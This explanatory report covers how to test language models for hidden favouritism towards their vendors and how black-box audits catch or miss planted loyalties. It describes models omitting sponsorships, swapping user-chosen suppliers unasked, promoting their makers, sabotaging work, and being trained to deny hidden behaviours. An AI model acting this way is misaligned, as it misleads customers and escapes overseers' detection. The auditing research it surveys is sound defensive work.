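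These intervals rest on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for fewer than a few hundred data points. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly redraws whole questions from the test set, with all their answers, and recalculates the gap each time. A firm with a statistician could go further and fit a model that separates the variation due to questions from variation due to other sources. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of model in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US standards agency NIST.

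### False alarms from testing many parties

A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. If the firm tests 20 parties and the model favours none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look favoured or disfavoured, assuming the tests are independent. Catal and colleagues and Monaco and colleagues both use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among a study's reported findings. When only one of 20 tests yields a finding, a result that extreme would have to occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

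If the cloud adviser didn't favour its vendor, a gap of at least 10 points, with 400 independent answers from each side, would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. That is convincing if the vendor was the one party the firm set out to test. If the firm tested 20 parties and this was the only finding, the result narrowly misses the stricter threshold needed for that many tests. The firm can keep most of its statistical power by naming the vendor in advance as the main test and using the tests of other parties only to find leads, which it can then retest on fresh questions. Awuni and colleagues did something similar by dividing their prompts into exploratory and confirmatory sets before starting the analysis.

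### Choosing control models

The subtraction works only if the controls show what the vendor's model would have chosen without its tie to the vendor. Nobody can observe that directly, and a poor control can make the estimate too high or too low.

A model from a rival cloud company is a bad control because it may favour that company's storage. It would then recommend the vendor's product less often, making the tested model look more biased towards the vendor than it is. An older model could have the same effect because its training data may not include the vendor's newest product. Supplying product descriptions helps with this gap in the training data but not with a rival model's bias.

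Other controls can hide a real tilt if they share the tested model's preferences. Vendors often train a model on ratings from another company's model, and those ratings may pass on preferences. Parikh examined Tulu 3, an open model whose later training used ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Where the two models had favoured different brands before that stage, it moved Tulu's choices about 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (90% interval 2 to 14), although the training data contained almost no brand comparisons. The size of the effect is uncertain because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating. If the cloud adviser runs on an OpenAI model, a control trained on ratings from OpenAI's models could share some of its preferences, and subtracting the control's result would remove them from the measured tilt.

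Controls from one country may also share a bias. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, found that GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American entities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. Catal and colleagues used one control each from China, Europe and the United States, and recalculated their results for every combination of the three. The gap stayed between 13 and 28 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ranged from −10 to +5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A firm using a single control could therefore have reported either sign for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which control it picked. The gap against each control is worth publishing alongside the average, because the statistical interval does not cover the choice of controls.

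The swap test helps here because the firm can run it on the vendor's model alone. If the vendor's name has a similarly large effect on the vendor's model and the controls, the likely explanation is popularity or a bias they all share. If the effect is much larger on the vendor's model, popularity is a poor explanation.

Neither method fully accounts for quality. A vendor's model may know the vendor's service unusually well and so write better code for it than for a rival's. Recommending that service might then suit a customer who wants working code, even though the controls would have chosen differently. If the adviser also writes code, the firm should check whether the code works for each supplier before calling the preference a fault.

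### Classifying the answers

A short script can count the choices if every answer ends with a single product name, but some answers recommend two products and some recommend none. In Parikh's test, 17% of replies to the two-step recommendation question contained no clear pick. Suppose the vendor's model recommends the vendor's storage in 30 of 100 answers and names no product in 25. Its rate is 30% if the firm includes those 25 answers and 40% if it leaves them out, so this decision alone could create the adviser's entire 10-point gap. The firm has to write down its counting rule before the test. Catal and colleagues, for example, split the credit when an output used several suppliers.

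People should check a sample of the classifications. Catal and colleagues had two people label 400 outputs, and the two agreed on 93%. Their script later matched the final labels 99.5% of the time. The team had used those labels to improve the script, however, so its accuracy on new outputs is probably a little lower.

Many evaluators have another AI model read the responses, and the evidence on whether these judges are biased is mixed. Awuni and colleagues found that each of their four model families received between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. Hiding the models' names may not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even without knowing who wrote what, and that revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. By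 contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found no detectable preference among models for their own text, with an upper bound of about 4 points. In that experiment, every model that judged product descriptions liked GPT-4's far more than people did.

The studies used different models and tasks, so both can be right. But a bias of 7 points would account for most of a 10-point gap, and the firm can't assume its own grader is free of it. The risk is smaller if the grader only extracts the name of the recommended product instead of judging which advice is better, so the firm should limit it to extraction where possible.

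Using two graders from different vendors is sensible but not enough. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' opinions affect their advice, used two such graders and hid from them which model had written each response. Their scores correlated at 0.98, but both graders came from families that were also under test, and their agreement cannot rule out a shared preference. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The AI Security Institute, a British government body (UK AISI), advises evaluators to test the grader itself on the task at hand. For the cloud adviser, that means comparing the grader's labels with human ones separately for the vendor's model and for the controls, because grader errors that favour one side can create a false gap, whereas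 errors equally common on both sides mostly make a real gap harder to detect.

### What a result supports

With 400 independent answers from each side, the firm could say that its model recommended the vendor's storage between 3 and 17 points more often than the controls did, on these tasks and on this date. If a swap test gives the same result, the firm can add that the name affected the choice even when the description stayed the same. It cannot say that the vendor intended this, or that customers ended up with worse storage. This is enough evidence for the firm to change its own prompt or raise the matter with the vendor, and then test again on new questions.

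A null result is easier to get than a positive one, and easier to overstate. The 10-point gap was "not statistically significant" at 100 answers, but the interval ran as high as 23 points, so a large tilt was still possible. To claim that any tilt is small, the firm needs to decide in advance how large a tilt it could tolerate, then show that the whole interval lies below that level. If it chooses 5 points, 400 answers for each side would be too few, because the margin would be ±6.4 points even if both sides recommended the vendor's storage in exactly 30% of answers. The firm would need about 650 each.

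Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average, such as 15 points towards the vendor for storage and 15 points away from it for backup. A null result for one product doesn't show that the model is neutral about another. Parikh found that AI companies' models favoured their own company's AI assistant but not its other products, so a firm that had tested only questions about web browsers would have missed the only category with a strong preference. Rare triggers and later changes to the model need separate tests.

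## What tests of commercial models have found

The published test closest to the cloud adviser's problem is VIBench, which Catal and colleagues built around their 20 software tasks and released in May 2026. It measures whether a model that writes code picks its own vendor's services more often than control models do. Other researchers have studied how models rank their makers' AI products, and what models recommend when a prompt contains a sponsor or an advertisement. Only some of this work concerns bias already in the model, and even those results vary widely between models.

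### Vendors' own services in generated code

Catal and colleagues tested ten models with ties to companies that sell cloud or AI services, two each for Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, and three control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Each task consisted of four small jobs. For storage, these were uploading a file, creating a temporary download link, reading a file's details and listing the stored files. The models received every job in three forms: a plain description, a piece of code with a gap to fill, and a description with a list of suppliers' documented services. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code in total.

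The table gives the gap between each model and the controls in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means a tilt towards the model's own vendor.

| Model | Vendor | Gap in single requests | Gap when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 (13.9 to 23.5) | +39.2 (33.7 to 44.4) |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.1) | +30.8 (24.8 to 36.8) |
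| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 (4.5 to 11.4) | +18.2 (13.6 to 22.6) |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 (1.6 to 4.6) | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 (1.9 to 4.1) | +2.4 (0.3 to 4.6) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 (1.4 to 3.8) | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) | +6.9 (2.5 to 11.1) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.6) | +3.3 (0.8 to 5.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 (−8.5 to −0.4) | +16.3 (11.0 to 21.7) |
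| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 (−17.3 to −10.3) | Not tested |

In single requests, six of the ten models favoured their own vendor by a statistically significant margin, and every vendor had at least one such model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for Google's services in 47% of its answers, while the controls did so in about 28%.

IBM's models have small gaps in percentage points, but the controls rarely chose IBM at all. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in 3.2% of its answers, compared with roughly 0.2% for the controls. It was more than ten times as likely to choose IBM, yet few customers would notice. The gap in percentage points is the better measure for a deployer because it shows the share of answers affected, though a rival of IBM might care more about the ratio.

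GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had no measurable gap in single requests, but the null result for Qwen is stronger. Its interval excludes a tilt of one point on these tasks, partly because hardly any model chooses Alibaba. GPT-5.4's interval allows a tilt of nearly four points.

Two models favoured their own vendor less than the control models did. Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services in 11.8% of its answers, less than half the controls' rate, and Google's in 44.7%. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain, because whether it favoured Google less or more than the controls depended on which control models the comparison included.

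A deployer can therefore infer little from the vendor alone about the size of a model's tilt, or even its direction. Google's two models were 23 points apart and Amazon's were 26. At Google, OpenAI and Alibaba the cheaper model had the larger tilt, but at Amazon the more expensive one did. These differences are evidence against each company having trained all its models to promote its services, though a particular model could still have been trained to do so. The form of the prompt also mattered. When it included a list of suppliers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tilt disappeared in single requests, while Nova Pro's remained.

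VIBench covers only Python code, and the services it compares differ in popularity and maturity. It also doesn't measure how much a tilt harms anyone. A model that advises customers about storage without writing code could behave differently from the same model in VIBench.

### How an agent's early choice spreads

Catal and colleagues also ran seven of the affiliated models and the three controls as agents to build small software projects of ten files each, in 2,000 runs. Four of the ten files did the same jobs as the single requests, so the results can be compared directly. All seven models favoured their own vendor in those files, and for six of them the gap was significantly wider than in the single requests. As an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google 71% of the time, compared with 32% for the controls.

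The team asked three of the models to write the whole project in one reply, without tools, to test whether agents plan for a single supplier because they know about all ten files from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash used its vendor's services in 43.2% of that code, compared with 79.0% when it worked as an agent. For Nova Pro the figures were 23.3% and 70.0%. GPT-5.4 Mini differed much less, at 37.9% and 43.5%. Working step by step therefore added a lot to the tilt for two of the three models, and knowing the whole project in advance doesn't account for it.

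The last four files in each project had no technical reason to use the earlier supplier. In the storage project, the agent first wrote code to upload a file, and later wrote code to read text from a scanned document, translate the text, summarise it and prepare it for search. A customer could store documents with Google and translate them with Amazon. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, as it did in 76% of runs, Google's average share of the later files was 90%.

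Part of that is ordinary good practice, since a single supplier means one account and one bill, and the controls help to show how much. Catal and colleagues compared projects with the same task, the same form of prompt and the same supplier in the first file. The vendor's share of the later files was 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45% for the controls. The difference was also large for GPT-5.4 Mini (81% against 35%), Nova Pro (83% against 51%) and GPT-5.4 (64% against 34%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shares were nearly equal (49% against 47%).

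The headline figure of 90% therefore overstates the favouritism by roughly a factor of two. A persistence rate can also mislead when the first choice was rare. Qwen 3.6 Plus had a rate of 78%, but it chose Alibaba for the first file in only 9 of 198 runs, so the interval is wide, from 44% to 100%.

The team also tried making the first choice for the models, either by providing the first file or by naming its supplier in the prompt. The three models they tested mostly stayed with the supplier they were given. They did so more often when it was their own vendor, by 28 points in one version and 20 in the other. In another variation, the models learned of the later jobs only after writing the first file, and their vendors' share of the later files was still between 66% and 87%.

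If the cloud-adviser firm ever lets the adviser set up customers' systems as well as recommend them, a test of storage recommendations would miss most of the effect. One early choice of storage could lead the adviser to add the vendor's translation, search and document services too, in files that the customer may never read.

### Suppliers that every model prefers

VIBench subtracts any preferences the models share, which can be far larger than the tilts in the table. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured these preferences in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, such as speech recognition, and analysed 591,083 usable answers.

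The researchers measured how concentrated the models' choices were with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The index is 0 if a model uses every supplier equally often and approaches 1 if it always uses one supplier out of many. When the models wrote code from scratch, the median index was 0.80. With ten suppliers, the index would be 0.80 if one supplier got 90% of the choices and the other nine split the rest equally.

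Speech recognition was the most extreme case. Google's services appeared in more than 78.7% of the code the seven models wrote for it, and in 98.6% of the code from DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek has no known tie to Google and serves as a control in VIBench, so a conflict of interest probably does not explain its result. Google's service may be common in the public code from which all these models learned. A high Gini index is therefore weak evidence of favouritism. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", so the shares may differ for customers who want a commercial cloud product.

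Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes replaced the service a program used with another supplier's without being asked, which is harder to excuse. One of the team had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. To test this systematically, the team gave models working or slightly broken programs built on a particular service and asked them to debug the code, translate it into Java, add tests or make other changes. They then counted the answers that switched to a different supplier's service. Instructions designed to prevent these replacements reduced their number but didn't eliminate them.

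The new supplier's merit is a poor defence for an unrequested replacement, because the user had already chosen a supplier. A deployer can also detect these replacements fairly easily by comparing the suppliers named in the customer's input with those in the output. This comparison doesn't require a control model, but the deployer would still need one to tell whether the changes favour the model's vendor.

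### How models rank their makers and themselves

A vendor has a direct interest in how its AI model answers customers who ask which model to buy. In an audit at Haverford College, *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models to rank competing AI products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational work, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. Models from all three companies did this, OpenAI's most strongly.

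A model would produce a shift of 0.2 positions if it moved its maker's product up one place in every fifth ranking and left the others unchanged. The effect is modest, about as large as the advantage Monaco and colleagues found for a little-known real brand over an invented one, though the two studies used quite different lists.

The benchmark comparison rules out the explanation that the company's products are better at these tasks, but it doesn't rule out fame. ChatGPT is so widely known that all three companies' models might overrate OpenAI's products. A comparison with control models could rule that out. Benchmarks also leave out price and reliability, which could reasonably change a recommendation.

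Parikh found that AI companies' models favoured their own assistant but not their makers' other products, which suggests that the preference may be related to the model's own identity. Lehr and colleagues tested that idea directly in a set of 72 experiments with eight models and about 41,000 queries. GPT-4o's preference for its own name vanished in the API and returned when one line in the prompt stated its identity. The models also associated good words with their own companies and chief executives more than with competitors.

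Several experiments tested simpler explanations. To check whether the name alone was prompting pleasant words, the team tried the line "You are not ChatGPT". It didn't produce the same preference, and often produced a stronger preference for the competitor. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a made-up AI model, so fame can't fully explain it. Adding instructions to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference unchanged. Open models from four other families showed the same general pattern.

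A preference that follows whatever name appears in the prompt is different from loyalty to a vendor. If GPT-4o favours Gemini because the prompt calls it Gemini, that doesn't help OpenAI. Many deployers rename the model, which might weaken a preference for the vendor or redirect it towards the deployer's brand. The storage adviser could test this by running the same questions with and without its product's name in the system prompt. Lehr and colleagues found self-preference in some more practical tasks, such as judging job candidates and proposals for AI technology, but the very large effects in the word tests don't indicate how often a model would recommend its vendor's storage.

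### A sponsor in the instructions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when their instructions contain a conflict of interest. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that named certain airlines as sponsors. The customer could choose a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one that cost slightly more than half as much. Most models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

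In another experiment, the customer named the unsponsored flight they wanted to book. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in 94% of conversations. The models did not make false statements about either flight, but they left things out. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to say that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average, and omitted its price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, yet it too nearly always left out the sponsorship. (GPT-4o did the classifying, so these figures include whatever errors it made.)

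The experiments measure how readily a model follows a commercial instruction against the customer's interests. They are not evidence that the models favour any airline, because Wu and colleagues shuffled which companies were sponsors, and without the instruction there would have been no sponsor to favour. For the cloud adviser, the experiments suggest that a single sentence from the vendor in a system message could change the advice.

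The team also varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted a model of each AI system's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission in money)

Here α is the system's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to what the customer loses and γ its sensitivity to what the booking company earns. Most systems had a moderate or high α and responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Sponsorship itself seems to explain much of their preference for the sponsored flight, and few models seem to have been calculating how to maximise the company's income. However, a model that recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to respond to a higher commission, which would make γ look smaller than it is.

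The effect of reasoning also varied by type of customer. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 percentage points (±10.4) for customers who appeared well off. For customers who appeared poor, the rate fell by 9 points (±10.5), which is compatible with no change. A deployer that tests with only one kind of imaginary customer could therefore get the wrong answer for the others. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

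Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference. Adding an instruction about whose interests to serve had a large effect on many models, but not always the intended one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to act only in the customer's interest. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, became less likely to recommend it whichever side the instruction favoured.

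Customers are unlikely to notice this kind of influence and alert the deployer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two randomised studies in which 2,012 people shopped with help from five leading models. Models instructed to persuade steered people towards sponsored products, and most people did not notice. Labels like those online shops already use were not enough to make the persuasion apparent. The cloud-adviser firm could therefore conclude very little from an absence of complaints.

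### An advertisement beside the question

Commercial text can also affect a model's answers when it contains no instruction. *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026) tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026).

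The effect varied widely between vendors. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, Jeannot (2026) reports that it was more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. At the other extreme, in four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure.

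The advertisement shifted the models' choices among medically acceptable treatments but did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The models' stated confidence didn't change, and only 29.9% of a set of free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Its influence was easier to see in the wording. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

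This experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than VIBench because each model served as its own baseline and only the advertisement changed. But the setting was artificial, since each conversation had one question and one advertisement, pasted straight into the prompt. A vendor does not create this effect if it shows an advertisement beneath a finished answer and keeps it out of the model's input. The experiment is closer to a deployer's search tool retrieving a supplier's brochure. The cloud-adviser firm could copy the design by running its test questions with and without the brochures in its database.

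### Size, variation and cause

The effect sizes are not directly comparable. VIBench's 39 points are the excess over control models in a coding task, whereas Grok's 83% is the raw rate at which it followed a sales instruction. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on medical answers, discusses the code study by Zhang and colleagues alongside the Haverford audit and a hiring study, and concludes that the mechanisms may carry over to health but the magnitudes may not. The same caution applies to storage. In single requests with no commercial text in the prompt, VIBench's tilts towards the vendor were below 20 points, and five of the ten models had a tilt of about 3 points or no measurable tilt. A firm can use the published numbers to decide how large a test it needs, but not as a substitute for running that test.

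It is also hard to guess how much a tilt harms customers. The drug advertisements mostly changed the choice between acceptable options, and a customer may lose little if the vendor's storage is about as good as a rival's. But deployers can't assume the harm will be small, because in the tests with sponsored flights the models recommended options that clearly cost the customer more.

No vendor's models came out well or badly in every test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost no tilt in VIBench's single requests, while GPT-5.1 pushed sponsored flights even when its instructions put the customer first. Newer Claude models largely resisted the drug advertisements, but the Haverford audit found some self-promotion in Anthropic's models, and VIBench included no Claude model. The studies also used different model versions, and vendors have since replaced several of them. Deployers should therefore test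 the exact model they use against each influence that could reach it.

Newer models still differ in how they give advice. Pradhan and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. All six argued for an assigned side at nearly full strength when asked. When a user wanted help with a decision about public policy, three of the models mostly followed the user's own leaning, Grok pushed its view, and the other two usually reached no verdict. Because every model could set its own position aside, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, whether or not the vendors intended them. Their study is about opinions, not products, but it shows how training can lead equally able models from different vendors to give different advice.

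A model's answers rarely reveal an influence. Models did not mention the sponsorship in about two thirds of the flight conversations, or the advertisement in about 70% of the medical answers. In the study of contested questions, the model did not disclose that it held a view in 85% of the replies that argued against the user's position. A deployer who read a sample of the adviser's answers for signs of bias would probably find little. Comparing answers across conditions, as these experiments did, works much better.

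The cause of a tilt is clear only where the researchers introduced it themselves, through a line stating the model's identity, a sponsor or an advertisement. The cause is still unknown for VIBench and the Haverford audit. Familiarity explains some preferences that models share. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in which five models, with no advertisement present, strongly favoured well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. But VIBench's gaps exclude any preference that the control models share, so familiarity could explain those gaps only if the models' training data differed.

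Catal and colleagues ran IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny on their own machine, because IBM offered no hosted version, and found that it favoured IBM by 2.6 points. IBM could not have inserted a hidden instruction there, so this small bias probably came from the model itself. An outsider with only API access can't make the same check on the closed models that showed much larger biases.

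## What black-box audits catch and miss when a loyalty is hidden

Comparing a model with control models works well for detecting a bias that appears in most conversations. But a secret loyalty may appear only under an activation condition, such as the mention of a certain customer. A deployer with only API access can then try to trigger the loyalty by sampling at random or guessing the condition.

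### What a clean random sample rules out

Suppose the cloud-adviser firm draws 3,000 requests at random from its traffic, sends them to the model and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives approximately the same limit. Over 10 million calls, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 bad answers.

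The sample is even weaker evidence against a loyalty that activates only under a rare condition. The last column of the table shows this for the earlier example of the defence contractor, which is mentioned in one request in 100,000.

| Random requests, no bad answer | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Bad answers that limit allows in 10 million calls | Chance that the sample met the condition at all |
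|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 95% |

A firm might be able to afford 300,000 short questions. But the table's figures also depend on the firm recognising a bad answer when it sees one. That is reasonable to expect for a leaked password, but a single recommendation of the vendor's storage looks the same whether or not a loyalty produced it. To measure a 10-point increase, the firm needs about 400 answers given under the activation condition. If the condition occurs in one request in 100,000, getting them would take 40 million requests. The firm would also have to know which 400 to look at, because even if the condition raised the vendor's share from 30% to 100%, the average over all requests would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

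Another weakness of random sampling is that it measures how often the condition came up in past traffic, but someone who knows the condition can meet it on purpose as often as they like.

A small test can sometimes be used to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number they had tested. The method should suit behaviours that some queries come close to producing, because these near misses reveal the trend. But a loyalty tied to one customer's name might produce no near misses. Queries without the name would then produce the behaviour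 at their ordinary rate, and the forecast would have no trend to extrapolate.

Other research tries to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour that has already been defined. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this on behaviours such as profanity and switching language. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by repeated sampling and training the original model further on them. These methods are of little use to the cloud-adviser firm, which has no examples to start from and cannot define the behaviour in advance.

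### Games with planted behaviours

Nobody can score an audit of a commercial model, because the auditor does not know what there was to find. Researchers therefore train test models to have a hidden behaviour and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can discover it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams had different kinds of access, so three in four is not a black-box success rate. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that look inside a model could recover the objective.

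Human teams are expensive and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to replace them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that one agent won the same game in 42% of attempts, using chat, data analysis and tools for looking inside the model. In one run, it hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. A separate agent, running hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers had planted in other test models.

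*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's own work, mostly behaved normally elsewhere, and had no training in hiding what they did. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. A human researcher then read a selection of the conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

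On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two included clear sabotage, which it usually scored as alarming, but averaging hid those scores and the summary report left the sabotage out. A deployer who commissions an automated audit should therefore read the most suspicious conversations as well as the totals. This was an easy case, because the auditor started with Anthropic identified as the possible victim and the models did not conceal anything.

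### AuditBench

To compare auditing tools on many hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 test models in total. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Every version then received weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour when asked.

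An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set of tools let the agent write the model's instructions and chat with the model, including in long conversations, much as a deployer can through an API. At the end of each run, the agent submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
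|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor with a standard set of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continued, with no chat format | 58.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between behaviours. With plain chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery, attempts to make the user emotionally attached, and self-promotion (summarising information in ways that made the model look good). Such behaviours appear in nearly every conversation. Of the 14 planted behaviours, self-promotion is the closest to the favouritism that an ordinary test looks for, so this result is encouraging for a deployer worried about broad favouritism.

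Plain chat did much worse on behaviours that depend on context. One group of models had a secret loyalty to Russia, subtly favouring its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent often failed to elicit this kind of behaviour at all, so it had little chance of identifying it.

Another group of models is closer to the cloud adviser with its defence contractor. These models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through plain chat. When it could have the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic researchers, so the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the activation condition. An auditor can't count on such a leak,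 but it is one of the few ways an audit found a condition nobody had guessed.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the behaviour it was hiding. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those hardest models, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared a test model with a reference model on the same benchmark. This brought large gains on models trained on documents, but the paper's main method stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

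Nobody knows which of these versions a real hidden loyalty would resemble, though anyone who planted one would presumably try to conceal it well. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour was trained in less narrowly. On the other hand, their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an October 2025 model far weaker than today's best, and stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (very roughly 20,000 words). A stronger agent with more time would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much.

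### Ten guesses and false alarms

A firm that used this agent would receive ten allegations, most of them wrong and possibly all, so a success rate of 58% does not mean that the agent knew the answer 58% of the time. The allegations would still be useful as leads. If one was that the model praises the vendor to customers in the defence industry, the firm could test it with a few hundred questions and some control models.

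All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench cannot show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence from a simpler kind of model. The researchers built 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke, and planted a flaw in 24 of them. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of those described a real effect that was too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not there.

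The 96% success rate shows that black-box access can be enough when conditions are favourable. Each stroke model took only 25 inputs and returned an exact number, and even the flaws confined to a subgroup affected at least 6% of patients. A script written for the purpose found all 24. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text, its answers vary from run to run, and its activation condition could be thousands of times rarer.

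### Tools that a commercial API may not offer

The three best tools in AuditBench all bypass the normal exchange of messages, which commercial APIs increasingly prevent. Developers can no longer supply the opening words of a reply on Anthropic's recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if they try, as Claude Fable 5 did. OpenAI used to have a separate interface for raw text continuation, the best of the three tools. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* labelled that interface "legacy" and said the company had no plans to release new models on it. The third tool, having the model write the user's next message, requires control over the hidden markers that separate the speakers, which a chat API normally adds itself.

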